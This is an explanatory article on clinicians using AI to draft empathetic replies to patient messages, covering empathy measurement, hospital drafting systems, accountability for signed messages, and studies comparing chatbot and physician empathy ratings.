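# When professionals hand their relational work to AI: empathy, oversight and responsibility

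## Relational work, AI drafting and what it means to answer for a message

Relational work is the part of a professional's job done through the relationship with the person they serve, such as listening, explaining, reassuring and consoling. A doctor does it when she tells a patient that a lump is probably harmless and stays on the line while he asks the same question again. A therapist does it for most of a session. A teacher does it when commenting on a failed essay in a way that is honest about the grade and still leaves the student willing to write another. A social worker does it when explaining to a mother why her son cannot come home yet.

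Much relational work consists of words, and language models (programs that generate text from patterns in enormous amounts of writing) can now write them on request. Professionals use the models for this, usually under their own names. Medicine is the best-documented case because hospitals built the drafting tool into the software that holds patients' charts, and that software logs every click.

### Felt and expressed empathy

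Felt empathy is the empathy a professional feels, while expressed empathy is what appears in their words or behavior, whatever they feel. A nurse can feel a patient's fear keenly and say nothing useful about it, or say exactly the right thing while thinking about something else.

The usual clinical definition of empathy includes both inner understanding and outward behaviour. Bikker, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring empathic, person-centred communication in primary care nurses*, describe relational empathy as the ability to understand a patient's situation, perspective and feelings, to communicate that understanding and check its accuracy, and to act on it with the patient in a helpful way. The patient sees everything except the understanding itself. A single written reply can communicate understanding, but checking its accuracy takes a second exchange, and acting on it takes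 someone who can, for example, write a prescription or offer an appointment.

Expressed empathy in writing has features that a reader can count. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, researchers coded replies to patients for validation (telling the patient that the worry makes sense), active listening, non-judgmental language, praise for seeking help and encouragement to follow up. These are all properties of the text, so a coder can identify them without knowing who or what wrote it.

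### How researchers score it

The CARE measure, short for Consultation and Relational Empathy, is a ten-question form that a patient fills in right after seeing a clinician. Stewart Mercer and colleagues developed it in Scotland for general practitioners, and nurses and other health workers later took it up, according to the official CARE Measure website. The patient rates how good the practitioner was at:

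- making the patient feel at ease
- letting the patient tell their story
- really listening
- being interested in the patient as a whole person
- fully understanding the patient's concerns
- showing care and compassion
- being positive
- explaining things clearly
- helping the patient to take control
- making a plan of action with the patient

Each of the ten questions is scored from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), so the total runs from 10 to 50. A patient may skip up to two questions, and each skipped question is given the average score of the others. For example, a patient who gives 36 points across eight questions has an average of 4.5, so the total is 36 plus twice 4.5, or 45. According to *Assessment of empathy by simulated patients*, the developers think the first six questions mainly measure the affective side of empathy and the last four its cognitive and behavioral side.

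The *CARE Patient Feedback Measure* (Mercer, 2004) includes a short explanation under each question. Under care and compassion, the patient judges whether the practitioner was "seeming genuinely concerned". "Seeming" is the right word, because patients can only score how concerned a practitioner appears. Other explanations assume that the patient and practitioner are in the same room. Under listening, for example, the good practitioner is "not looking at the notes or computer as you were talking". That criterion doesn't apply to a written reply, so anyone who uses the CARE form to rate a message has to stretch it beyond the setting it assumes.

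The form has limits even in the clinic. Bikker and colleagues collected it from 774 patients of 17 Scottish practice nurses. The average score was 45.9 out of 50, and 48 percent of patients gave the maximum. Because so many scores were at the top, it took about 60 forms per nurse to tell the nurses apart with a reliability of 0.6, below the 0.8 normally required for high-stakes assessment. The ten answers were also very consistent with one another (0.97 on a scale of internal consistency with a maximum of 1), which suggests that patients were recording one overall impression ten times. That impression correlated fairly well with satisfaction with the visit (0.54), but only weakly with whether patients felt better able to understand and cope with their illness (0.19). The team had predicted this difference, since coping with an illness is not the same as liking the nurse. The weak correlation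 still matters when someone offers an empathy score as evidence of good care.

The alternative is a single rating from an observer. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) took 195 medical questions from a public Reddit forum and showed three licensed health professionals two unlabelled replies to each, one from a doctor and one from ChatGPT. The professionals, but not the patients, rated "the empathy or bedside manner provided" on a five-point scale from "not empathetic" (1) to "very empathetic" (5), and the researchers averaged the three ratings. They compare this to judging figure skating, where no true score exists and the panel's consensus has to serve.

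*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), a systematic review, ranks the single rating as less detailed than the CARE form. That is true, but if the form's ten answers mostly repeat one impression, the lost detail may not matter much. Who gives the rating probably matters more. Patients complete the CARE form about an encounter they have just had, whereas panel scores come from clinicians reading other people's messages.

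To pool results from both kinds of scale, reviewers calculate the standardized mean difference, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the spread of the scores. With the Scottish spread of 5.9 points, a 3-point gap on the CARE form is about 0.5. A half-point gap on a 1-to-5 rating with a spread of 1 is also 0.5, though the two scales may not measure the same thing.

### From the patient's message to the signed reply

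A patient portal is a secure website or app where patients read their records and write to their care team. The hospitals described below used record systems from Epic, the largest American vendor of electronic health records, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, which are now several generations old.

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes the version that Stanford ran in the summer of 2023. The record system first passes a patient's message to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Epic chose because it was cheap to run, and the model classifies it as general, results, medications or paperwork. Each category has its own prompt, the standing instructions to the model. The system adds the patient's message, details such as name, age and allergies, and the last clinic note to that prompt, and GPT-4 writes a reply. Stanford excluded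 messages that were not in English, had attachments or came from a proxy writing on the patient's behalf. Of the 12,844 messages that clinicians answered, a quarter had no draft, mostly for those reasons.

The prompt determines much of a draft's voice. *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* (Afshar, Gao and colleagues, 2024) includes five candidate prompts from UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. All five cast the model as a primary care provider and asked for a positive or optimistic tone. The draft therefore uses "I" to mean the doctor before the doctor has read it.

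In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) report that drafts at UC San Diego took an average of 55 seconds to arrive on one day in January 2024. If no draft arrived within four minutes, the doctor saw only the patient's message. Otherwise the doctor saw the message, the draft and two buttons, "Start with Draft" and "Start Blank Reply". "Start with Draft" opened the draft for editing and added a friendly sign-off with the doctor's name. By default, the text also included a line telling the patient that part of the message was automatic and that the doctor had reviewed and edited it, so this line was in the reply before the doctor had done either.

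Other hospitals handled the last step differently. UW Health told patients in general terms that AI might help draft replies but did not label individual messages. At the university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, the software did not let clinicians send a draft directly, and the responsible clinician had to review it (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*). Such a rule ensures that a clinician opens the draft, but not that they read it carefully, given automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking.

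A few published pairs of AI drafts and final messages show what editing can look like. One San Diego patient wrote that a sore knee had improved but an elbow hurt. The draft expressed gladness about the knee and suggested that the elbow might need an x-ray or physical therapy. The doctor kept the model's expression of gladness word for word but replaced its medical advice, writing that an x-ray would probably show little without an injury and that an examination should come first.

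By contrast, a clinician in Groningen edited a correct but dry AI draft to a patient with a recent norovirus infection who had asked about a stool test. The clinician changed the advised wait from three weeks to four, and added sympathy for the stomach flu and a "Get well soon".

Another San Diego draft, to a patient on a weight-loss prescription, wished the patient safe travels to Thailand. It also offered, in the doctor's voice, to prescribe a 1.75 mg dose that the pharmacy had in stock, recommended an appointment to discuss the change, and promised to update the chart and review the records. The doctor kept the pleasantries but raised a concern about the dose's strength and side effects, asked what the patient thought, and wrote that the records review was already done. A draft reply can therefore contain offers and promises that someone has to keep.

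### Why hospitals wanted it

Patients send far more messages than they used to. Researchers at NYU Langone Health analyzed the Epic records of more than 140 million patients. AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026) reports that annual messages per active patient rose from 0.99 in 2020 to 2.50 in 2025, an increase of 153 percent. These messages did not replace appointments. Office visits rose 17 percent over the same period, and phone calls fell only 6 percent.

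This work falls to people who already have full clinics. *More Tethered to the EHR* (Arndt, Micek and colleagues, 2024) followed 141 primary care physicians at UW Health. Between the year before the pandemic and the year to March 2023, requests for medical advice rose from 9.8 to 15.3 for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, and time in the inbox rose from 57 to 71 minutes. Ayers and colleagues cite an estimate of 2.3 minutes of record work per patient message. On that estimate, the extra requests alone would account for about 12 of the extra 14 minutes, a rough but believable match. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* (Holmgren, Sinsky and colleagues, 2024) found that 200,081 physicians across the country averaged 5.8 hours in the record system per eight hours of scheduled care, 0.8 of them in the inbox. About two and a half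 of the 5.8 hours fell outside clinic hours.

The case was a little weaker than it looks from the headline numbers, because inbox time at UW Health had already levelled off. It dipped from 74 to 71 minutes in the final year, shortly before UW Health switched on its drafting tool.

Hospitals had tried other ways to reduce the message load. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) recount in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* that Medicare, the federal insurance program, introduced billing codes for messages that involve medical decisions and take more than five minutes of clinician time in a week. Billing reduces the load by discouraging patients from writing. Ayers and colleagues point to evidence that patients who heard they might have to pay sent fewer messages. Handing replies to less trained staff has an obvious drawback too. AI drafting was supposed to save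 time on each reply without reducing patients' access. Tai-Seale and colleagues sized their San Diego trial to detect a 20 percent cut in the time doctors spent on messages, but that saving did not materialize.

Guo and colleagues found that clinicians reported stress from inappropriate or emotionally difficult messages, as well as from the time messages took. Relational work is hardest with these messages, especially late in the evening, when a tool that begins every reply kindly looks attractive. One San Diego doctor said that the empathic tone "makes me feel better sending it".

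### Four ways of answering for a message

Suppose the San Diego doctor had sent the prescription draft without editing it and written the prescription, and the dose had made the patient ill. People would say the doctor has to answer for it. That can mean at least four things.

Answering for a message begins with explaining it. If a patient asks why the doctor offered a particular dose, a doctor who weighed the AI's draft and agreed with it can give reasons, but one who skimmed it can honestly say only that a computer proposed the dose and nobody stopped it. The doctor also has to answer for the kind words, because the patient wants to know whether the doctor meant them.

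A licensing board, which grants doctors the right to practice and can revoke it, judges whether a doctor's conduct met the standards of the profession. It can act on careless practice even when the patient is not harmed. It has authority only over people who hold a license, and neither GPT-4 nor Epic holds one.

Damages are money for an injury. The payer may be an insurer or a hospital whose staff never saw the message, so a patient can be fully compensated without receiving any explanation, or receive a sincere explanation and no money. Guo and colleagues list liability among the worries that clinicians already had about portal messages.

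Correcting the system means changing it so that the next draft does not make the same offer to the next patient. Of the parts of answering for a message, this is the one clinicians are least able to do. In Groningen, clinicians had no access to the prompts, which the hospital fixed at deployment, and an agreement with Epic barred the researchers from publishing them. At UW Health, the hospital could rewrite the prompt, but Epic had set the model's other controls in advance.

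In *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 23 studies of drafting tools and concluded that the field still needed practical guidelines on disclosure and accountability. Without them, responsibility falls mostly on the clinician who signs the message. That clinician can have to answer to the patient, the board and the court for a reply whose instructions someone else wrote. Critics call this position a moral crumple zone because a person absorbs the blame for a system over which they had little control. UW Health's team did use sample replies from its clinicians when it rebuilt the prompt, and in daily use a clinician who disliked a draft could press a thumbs-down button.

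## Empathy ratings of chatbots and clinicians

The best-known evidence that a language model can write empathetic medical replies is the Reddit study by Ayers and colleagues, published in April 2023. The clinicians on its panel rated 45.1 percent of ChatGPT's replies as empathetic or very empathetic, against 4.6 percent of the doctors' replies. By the end of 2024, at least 14 more studies had made a similar comparison, and most also found the AI's replies more empathetic. The size of this lead, and whether it would hold against a doctor writing to her own patient, depends heavily on how each team set up the comparison.

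### The Reddit study

The questions came from r/AskDocs, a forum with about 474,000 members where anyone can post a medical question and volunteers answer. Moderators check the credentials of those who say they are doctors. The researchers drew the 195 exchanges at random from October 2022 and kept the doctor's first reply. In late December they pasted each question into a fresh ChatGPT session, which ran GPT-3.5, and saved the answer. They removed giveaways, such as statements that the writer was an AI, and shuffled the two answers in each pair before the raters saw them.

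The raters gave ChatGPT an average of 3.65 on the five-point empathy scale and the doctors 2.15, a little above "slightly empathetic". They also rated the quality of the chatbot's information higher (4.13 against 3.26) and preferred its reply overall in 78.6 percent of 585 comparisons.

One published example involves a person who had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The doctor replied that it sounded like the person would be fine, advised flushing the eye, and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT first said it was sorry to hear about the accident, then explained how to rinse the eye for 15 minutes, listed the symptoms that would need urgent care, and mentioned at the end that blindness was unlikely. The raters gave ChatGPT 4.67 for empathy and the doctor 2.33. A reader can reasonably find the doctor's reply kinder, because it addressed the patient's fear first.

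Ayers and colleagues express the gap as a 9.8 times higher prevalence of empathetic replies, which is 45.1% divided by 4.6%. The 2026 review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* repeats the number but mistakenly calls it an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds of an empathetic reply were 45.1 to 54.9, or 0.82, for ChatGPT and 4.6 to 95.4, or 0.048, for the doctors, so the odds ratio is about 17.

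Neither figure is a good summary, because both depend on the cutoff the researchers chose. They counted a reply as empathetic if its average score was 4 or more. With a cutoff of 3, "moderately empathetic", the shares become 85.1 and 19.5 percent, and the ratio falls to 4.4. At the cutoff of 4, more than half of ChatGPT's replies also fell short. The difference of 1.5 points between the two averages doesn't depend on a cutoff.

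### Pooling the comparisons

Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, searched for all studies up to November 2024 that compared the empathy of chatbots and human professionals, and found 15. In 13 of them, raters scored at least one chatbot as significantly more empathetic than the professionals. In the other two, both about skin conditions, the professionals did better.

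The reviewers pooled results from 13 studies, though not the same 13. They left out a cancer study that favored AI, because it had tested several models on the same questions, and one of the two dermatology studies, because it reported no usable scores. The pooled standardized mean difference (SMD) was 0.87 in favor of AI (95 percent confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20).

A difference of 0.87 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen AI reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human reply about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. This assumes that both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. Measured in those standard deviations, the AI score minus the human score then has a mean of 0.87 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The probability that it is above zero equals the probability that a standard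 normal variable is below 0.87 ÷ 1.41, or 0.62, which is 73 percent.

The studies behind the average had very different results. The SMDs in the table come from Howcroft and colleagues, and the last column gives the result of the same calculation for each study.

| Questions about | Who wrote the human replies | Model | SMD | Chance that the AI reply scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient complaints | Patient relations officers | GPT-4 | 2.08 | 93% |
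| General health, on Reddit (Ayers and colleagues) | Volunteer doctors | GPT-3.5 | 1.91 | 91% |
| General health, on a German website | Panel of specialists | GPT-4 | 1.44 | 85% |
| Laboratory results, on Reddit | Doctors | GPT-4 | 1.44 | 85% |
| Thyroid conditions | Surgeons | GPT-4 | 1.42 | 84% |
| Mental health, on Reddit | Licensed mental health professionals | GPT-4 | 0.97 | 75% |
| Breast reconstruction | Plastic surgeons and advanced practice providers | GPT-4 | 0.83 | 72% |
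| Autism | Doctors | GPT-4 | 0.80 | 71% |
| Hospital reception queries | Reception nurses | GPT-3.5 | 0.79 | 71% |
| Internal medicine, by patient portal | Doctors, nurses and frontline staff | GPT-4 | 0.48 | 63% |
| Lupus | Rheumatologists | GPT-4 | 0.23 | 56% |
| Multiple sclerosis | Neurologists | GPT-3.5 | 0.15 | 54% |
| Skin conditions | Dermatologists | GPT-3.5 | −0.99 | 24% |

I-squared, the share of the variation between study results that goes beyond what chance would produce, is 97 percent here. This means the studies measured many different effects, and 0.87 is their average. Even among the nine GPT-4 studies, results vary so much that the result of a tenth study of the same kind could plausibly fall anywhere from no difference to an SMD of about 2.1.

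Some of the variation in standardized mean differences (SMDs) comes from how they are calculated. Ayers and colleagues averaged three raters' scores for each reply before measuring how much the scores varied. Averaging cancels part of the disagreement between raters, which reduces the spread. Because the SMD is divided by the spread, this makes it larger. A team that analyzes each rating separately will get a smaller SMD from the same data.

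The pooled SMD was 0.51 for the four GPT-3.5 studies, with an interval from −0.14 to 1.16 that includes zero, and 1.03 for GPT-4, with an interval from 0.71 to 1.35. The higher GPT-4 figure may not reflect progress between model generations, because the difference between the two groups could easily be chance (P = .16) and the groups also differ in their questions, raters and human writers.

The 2026 review reports a larger SMD of 1.02 (interval 0.44 to 1.60) from four studies. This does little to confirm the earlier result, because three of the four (the German website, autism and multiple sclerosis studies) are already in the table. The only new study concerns inflammatory bowel disease, and its raters scored ChatGPT and the gastroenterologists almost equally, at 3.98 and 3.95.

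When the reviewers dropped that study, their SMD rose to about 1.25. This is hard to reconcile with the figures Howcroft and colleagues give for the remaining three studies (1.44, 0.80 and 0.15), which have a simple average of 0.80. The 2026 team had to estimate some missing spreads, which may explain the gap. Either way, the 1.02 is not good evidence that the AI's lead grew between the two reviews.

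The 2026 reviewers found no randomized trials, which assign people to conditions by chance, but Howcroft and colleagues counted one, the study of reception nurses in China. Patients there spoke their questions aloud, software transcribed them, GPT-3.5 wrote answers that a human could block, and the patients heard the answers as audio. Of the 15 studies, this one came closest to a spoken conversation, but the people who scored empathy only read the transcripts.

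### Who wrote the human replies

The doctors in Ayers and colleagues' study were unpaid volunteers on Reddit, answering strangers whose records they didn't have and whom they would probably never hear from again. In 94 percent of the exchanges, there was only one question and one reply. A quarter of the doctors' replies had 17 words or fewer. Unsurprisingly, raters found such replies brusque, and the replies are weak evidence about how doctors write to people they know.

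Of the 15 studies in the earlier review, only two had professionals answering their own patients with access to the records. In the internal medicine portal study, the AI's lead was 0.48, a little over half the average. In the dermatology study at the bottom of the table, the professionals were rated clearly higher. Two studies are too few to be conclusive, but these two look most like how a hospital would use the tool, and neither found an AI lead as large as the average.

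*Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared clinicians' original answers to 59 messages from Stanford's patient records with AI answers. Thirty members of the public rated how satisfied they were with the answers, and the AI averaged 3.96 out of 5 and the clinicians 3.05. The clinicians' answers averaged only 254 characters, perhaps 45 words, so short replies from clinicians are not limited to Reddit.

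The comparison favored the AI in one respect. The researchers generated answers with two AI systems, with and without special prompting, had clinicians grade them, and showed the public only the best version. The clinicians' answers were whatever they had sent on an ordinary working day.

### The two dermatology studies

In the pooled dermatology study, raters compared GPT-3.5's replies to patient messages with replies from the patients' own dermatologists. Physician raters found the dermatologists' replies more empathetic (P = .001). Non-physician raters also tended to find them more empathetic, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = .09).

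The other study put Med-PaLM 2, a model built for answering medical questions, into live text chats, with a human expert checking its messages. Coders then counted statements of appreciation, acknowledgment and compassion in the transcripts. The clinicians made more of these statements in total, but the AI expressed compassion more often. So even here, which of them was more empathetic depends on whether thanking someone and acknowledging what they said count as much as expressing sympathy.

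According to the live-chat study, nobody had prompted its model to produce empathic language. That can't be the whole explanation, because Howcroft and colleagues note that the other teams didn't ask for empathy either, and their chatbots were still rated more empathic than clinicians. The focus on dermatology is also an unlikely cause. A more likely one is the contact between clinician and patient. In one study the dermatologists were writing to their own patients, and in the other the clinicians could respond to what the patient had just typed.

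The bowel disease study offers some support for this. On its excerpts from consultations with several turns, raters found ChatGPT less empathetic than the gastroenterologists and worse overall. The researchers suggested that the model may miss emotional cues that build up over a conversation. If so, a test with a single question and reply leaves out the part where clinicians have the advantage. However, both dermatology studies used models that are now several generations old, and a current model might pick up those cues.

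### How much of the lead is length

ChatGPT's replies to Reddit questions averaged 211 words, and the doctors' averaged 52. A longer reply has more room for sympathy, explanation and advice, so it is hard to tell whether raters rewarded kindness or just effort. Ayers and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, and they tried to check it by looking only at the doctors' longer replies. Raters still preferred the chatbot 71.4 percent of the time when the doctors' replies were above the median length, and 62.0 percent of the time when they were in the longest quarter.

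The trend is consistent with length affecting the ratings, but the check can't show how the replies would compare at equal length, because the two groups barely overlap in length. Three quarters of the doctors' replies had 62 words or fewer, while three quarters of ChatGPT's had 168 or more.

Other studies controlled the length of replies directly, with conflicting results. In the breast reconstruction study, medical students rated full and brief versions of ChatGPT's replies, and the brief ones did not score significantly higher than replies from surgeons and other providers (P = .125). But in the cancer study that Howcroft and colleagues left out of their pool, three chatbots were told to keep to the doctors' average of 125 words, and physicians still rated all three as more empathetic than the doctors.

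Length alone does not make a reply seem empathetic. One person on Reddit wrote about bleeding and a painful swelling near the tailbone. ChatGPT answered at length with a list of possible causes, including anal cancer, and the raters gave it 2.00 for empathy. Kim and colleagues found that satisfaction was higher with longer replies from clinicians, but the length of the AI's replies made no clear difference. This suggests that very short replies look dismissive, but that extra words add little once a reply is long enough to avoid that.

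The coding in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* also suggests that raters disliked the doctors' replies largely because the doctors sounded busy. The coders scored each feature of a reply from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). The largest difference was in how hurried the writer seemed, with 2.42 for the doctors and 1.11 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT also scored higher for validation, reassurance, listening and collaborative language, and the two scored the same on medical jargon.

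Whether to correct for length depends on what the comparison is for. A researcher who wants to know whether a model's replies are more empathetic than a doctor's has to compare replies of equal length. A hospital needs to know whether its patients prefer the long reply a model can produce in seconds or the short one a doctor has time to type, so it should compare the replies at their actual lengths. It should also consider that patients have to read the extra text and that a doctor who signs the reply has to check it.

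### Who gave the scores

None of the raters in the 15 studies had asked the questions whose answers they rated. They were clinicians, medical students, psychology trainees, members of the public, or patients standing in for the person who had asked. The five clinicians who rated the Reddit replies were coauthors of the paper. They knew what the study was about but not which replies came from a chatbot.

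In the lupus study, the result depended on who rated the replies and in which language. In Chinese, rheumatologists rated GPT-4's replies 0.48 points higher than their colleagues' replies on a ten-point scale, while patients saw no clear difference. In English, patients rated GPT-4's replies 1.32 points higher, while rheumatologists saw no clear difference.

Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated scales, typically a single question scored from 1 to 5. The exception is the multiple sclerosis study, in which 1,133 people with the disease filled in the validated CARE form. AI's lead was 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50, the smallest of any study in the table that favored AI. Satisfaction with the two sets of answers did not differ significantly. The smaller lead is weak evidence that better measurement shrinks AI's advantage, because the study used only four commonly asked patient emails.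 The large number of raters makes the ratings of those answers more precise, but it doesn't show how AI would compare on other emails.

Raters in the Reddit study also saw the two replies together, so every terse answer from a doctor appeared next to a long, courteous one. In real life a patient gets one reply. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* tested the single-reply format with 1,454 American adults recruited online. Each participant saw one reply, drawn from a representative third of the same exchanges, and imagined being the patient. ChatGPT still scored higher, 3.25 against 2.60, whatever participants were told about the author, but the gap had shrunk from 1.5 points to 0.65. Some of that drop may have come from using the public as raters instead of clinicians, since the study changed both the raters and the format.

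In the same study, ChatGPT's warmth varied less than the doctors'. The features the coders counted explained 62 percent of the variation in empathy scores among the doctors' replies, but only 22 percent among ChatGPT's. Some doctors wrote warmly and others didn't, and their ratings reflected this. One doctor, answering a frightened 28-year-old who had read that people with an untreated heart defect live to 35 on average, wrote "YOU are not a statistic" and explained why the average didn't apply. ChatGPT's replies may be more alike because models repeat a template that readers like, as Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues propose in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*.

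Raters who are "blinded" may still recognize which replies came from a chatbot. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), a study of replies to real questions about medication, three evaluators tried to identify ChatGPT's replies. The beginner got 69 of 70 right, and the advanced and expert evaluators got all 70. The AI's replies had a median of 186 words and the physicians' 77, so length alone gave a strong hint. Physicians outperformed ChatGPT in that study. Raters who recognize a chatbot's reply may score it according to their opinion of chatbots, which can raise or lower the score. Most teams removed sentences in which a chatbot identified itself, but this does not solve the problem once people know how chatbots write.

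Finally, empathy ratings do not measure whether advice is sound. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (2024), the German website study, researchers asked GPT-4 to answer 100 real questions as if it were a physician. Sixty-four patients rated its answers 4.18 for empathy and the specialists' answers 2.70. Physicians who checked the answers flagged a few of ChatGPT's as potentially harmful, and the patients had rated those answers highly too. The specialists' answers contained more harmful suggestions and scored lower for correctness, so this is not a reason to prefer the specialists. But it does mean that patients cannot rely on feeling well cared for to detect mistakes by either ChatGPT or a specialist.

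### What people with cancer preferred

Studies from 2025 and 2026 address some of these faults, starting with the choice of raters. In *Patient perceptions of empathy in physician and artificial intelligence chatbot responses* (Chen, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025), people with cancer rated replies to questions about cancer. They too found the chatbots more empathetic than the physicians. Only 45 patients took part, and most were white, male and over 65.

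Comparing AI with palliative care physicians is a harder test, because much of these doctors' work consists of talking with seriously ill people about bad news. According to *AI vs. Physician-Generated Empathic Statements in Cancer*, a September 2026 summary by the Center to Advance Palliative Care, 72.4 percent of people with cancer preferred the empathic statements written by AI to those written by palliative care physicians. The researchers gave both the same prompt and standardized the length, so longer answers could not explain the preference.

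The design matches a study that Mayo Clinic ran in Minnesota between April and June 2025 with 202 participants. Mayo Clinic's *Patient Preferences In Empathetic Communication By AI Vs Human Authorship* gives the study's purpose as comparing patients' preferences when they do and don't know who wrote the words. According to the registry record, reproduced in Syfrah (2025), the participants had cancer and were already patients of the palliative care clinic. Each saw two brief empathetic statements about their illness, one by an AI and one by a palliative care physician, written independently from the same instructions. Half the surveys labelled the authors and half did not.

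This comparison is much fairer than the one on Reddit, and most patients still preferred the AI's text. If the study used a single pair of statements, as the record suggests, it shows only that they preferred one particular text to another, and a different physician might have written a better one. The multiple sclerosis study, which used four emails, has the same problem.

The other limit is that the task was to write a short empathetic statement to nobody in particular, which palliative care physicians rarely do. They are trained to find out what a patient already knows and fears before they respond, and the test gave them no patient to ask. The researchers identified positive language as a possible reason for the preference, but a hopeful tone can please a reader and still be wrong for someone whose cancer is getting worse.

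### Newer models and physicians working with AI

Nearly all the figures so far come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026), assessors scored replies from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to health questions on Reddit on ten qualities, including empathy. More than 90 percent of the ratings agreed that Gemini's replies were empathetic. GPT-5 fell short of 90 percent and drew significantly more disagreement than Gemini. On nine of the ten qualities, at least 45 percent of the ratings for forum doctors' replies were negative. Later models therefore still outscore doctors who volunteer on forums, but newer models are not necessarily more empathetic.

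Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026), in *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, reached a similar conclusion with better source material. They took 50 questions from a collection based on American government health websites and 50 from an online consultation service, and compared the expert answers with those of several models. An automatic classifier labelled "caring" as the dominant emotion in 33.3 percent of the physicians' answers to the consultation questions and 92 percent of GPT-5's. But when patients rated the emotional tone of answers to the website questions, the physicians and GPT-5 without special instructions both scored 2.3 out of 5.

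GPT-5's prose was also much harder to read. By a standard readability formula, its answers to the consultation questions required more than 17 years of schooling, compared with 12.5 for the physicians' answers. Instructing it to be empathetic lowered its figure to about 13, which suggests that both warmth and plainness depend on the prompt.

The paper also concludes that no model surpassed the physicians on accuracy. This was inevitable because the experts had given every physician answer to the website questions a perfect 5.00, so a model could at best tie, and several did.

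In the most useful part of the paper, the team asked models to rewrite the physicians' answers to be clearer and warmer while keeping the medical content the same. On the website questions, patients scored the emotional tone of the rewrites between 4.2 and 4.9, up from 2.3 for the originals. Those originals were reference pages not written for any particular patient, so there was a lot of room for improvement. Still, Howcroft and colleagues had proposed this arrangement, in which the clinician decides what to tell the patient and the AI works on the tone. Hospital drafting tools use the opposite order, with the AI writing a draft that the clinician then edits.

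*Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026) tested the order hospitals use, in which AI writes a draft and a clinician revises it. The researchers wrote 15 questions across three scenarios about patients near death in intensive care. They collected answers from physicians alone, from ChatGPT alone, and from physicians who revised a ChatGPT draft. Raters scored the revised drafts highest, and the advantage was larger for empathy than for medical validity. The researchers warn that they can't separate the effect of the AI draft from the effect of writing in two stages. Physicians might have improved just as much by returning to their own drafts and revising them, which the study didn't test.

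All of these studies measure only opinions about texts. Finding out whether a kinder reply helps patients requires giving it to real patients and measuring what happens to them. Urologists at Fudan University Shanghai Cancer Center did this in a randomized trial with men about to be treated for prostate cancer. The ASCO Post's *LLM-Based Preoperative Patient Communications Alleviate Anxiety, Physician Workload* (2026) reports that AI-assisted communication before surgery significantly reduced the patients' anxiety and the clinicians' workload, and brought up concerns that nobody had addressed before. Anxiety is the patient's own experience, so this result doesn't depend on a rater's taste in prose. The men may have felt calmer because the messages were kind or because someone had finally answered their questions, and the trial was not designed to separate the two.

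## What patients think when told that AI wrote the message

Most of the raters in these comparisons did not know who had written the replies they scored. A patient's clinic may tell her who wrote a message, or she may guess, and then she judges the author as well as the words. Researchers can separate the two judgments by controlling what readers believe about the author. The most useful experiment of this kind in medicine comes from Duke University Health System in North Carolina.

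### The Duke experiment

In late 2023, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues surveyed a standing panel of volunteers, 96 percent of them current or former Duke patients, for *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025). Of 2,511 members, 1,455 responded. Over three weeks the researchers sent them three short scenarios, each with a patient's message and a reply. Participants rated on five-point scales how satisfied they were, how useful the information was and how cared for they felt.

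The patient's message was a routine refill request, a question about a side effect, or a question about a scan that might show cancer. Either Duke physicians wrote the reply as they normally would, or GPT-3.5 wrote it and physicians made minimal changes. The reply was labeled as written by the clinician, labeled as written by AI, or left unlabeled. The researchers assigned the 18 versions at random, so some people read a doctor's reply labeled as AI's and others read GPT-3.5's reply labeled as a doctor's.

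The false labels are necessary because, if every label were true, nobody could tell whether a low score for an AI reply came from the writing or the label. The researchers used every combination of the two kinds of text and the three labels, so they could measure the effects of text and label separately.

| Comparison | Difference in satisfaction, in points out of 5 (95% interval) | Share who were satisfied |
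|---|---|---|
| AI's text against doctors' text | 0.30 higher (0.23 to 0.37) | 85.0% against 75.6% |
| Clinician label against AI label | 0.13 higher (0.05 to 0.22) | 82.0% against 78.0% |
| No label against AI label | 0.09 higher (0.01 to 0.17) | 81.0% against 78.0% |

Raters also scored the AI's text 0.28 points higher on usefulness and 0.43 points higher on feeling cared for, the largest difference in the study. This agrees with the blinded ratings. Here most of the raters were patients of the health system, though they were still not the people who had sent the messages.

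The 0.13 compares two labels on the same mix of texts, so it does not mean that patients liked AI replies less than doctors' replies once they knew. The researchers found no interaction between author and label, meaning that the label's effect did not detectably depend on whether AI or a doctor wrote the text. Adding the two effects therefore gives a rough estimate. An AI reply with an honest label would score about 0.17 points above a doctor's reply with an honest label (0.30 minus 0.13), and about 0.21 above a doctor's reply with no label (0.30 minus 0.09).

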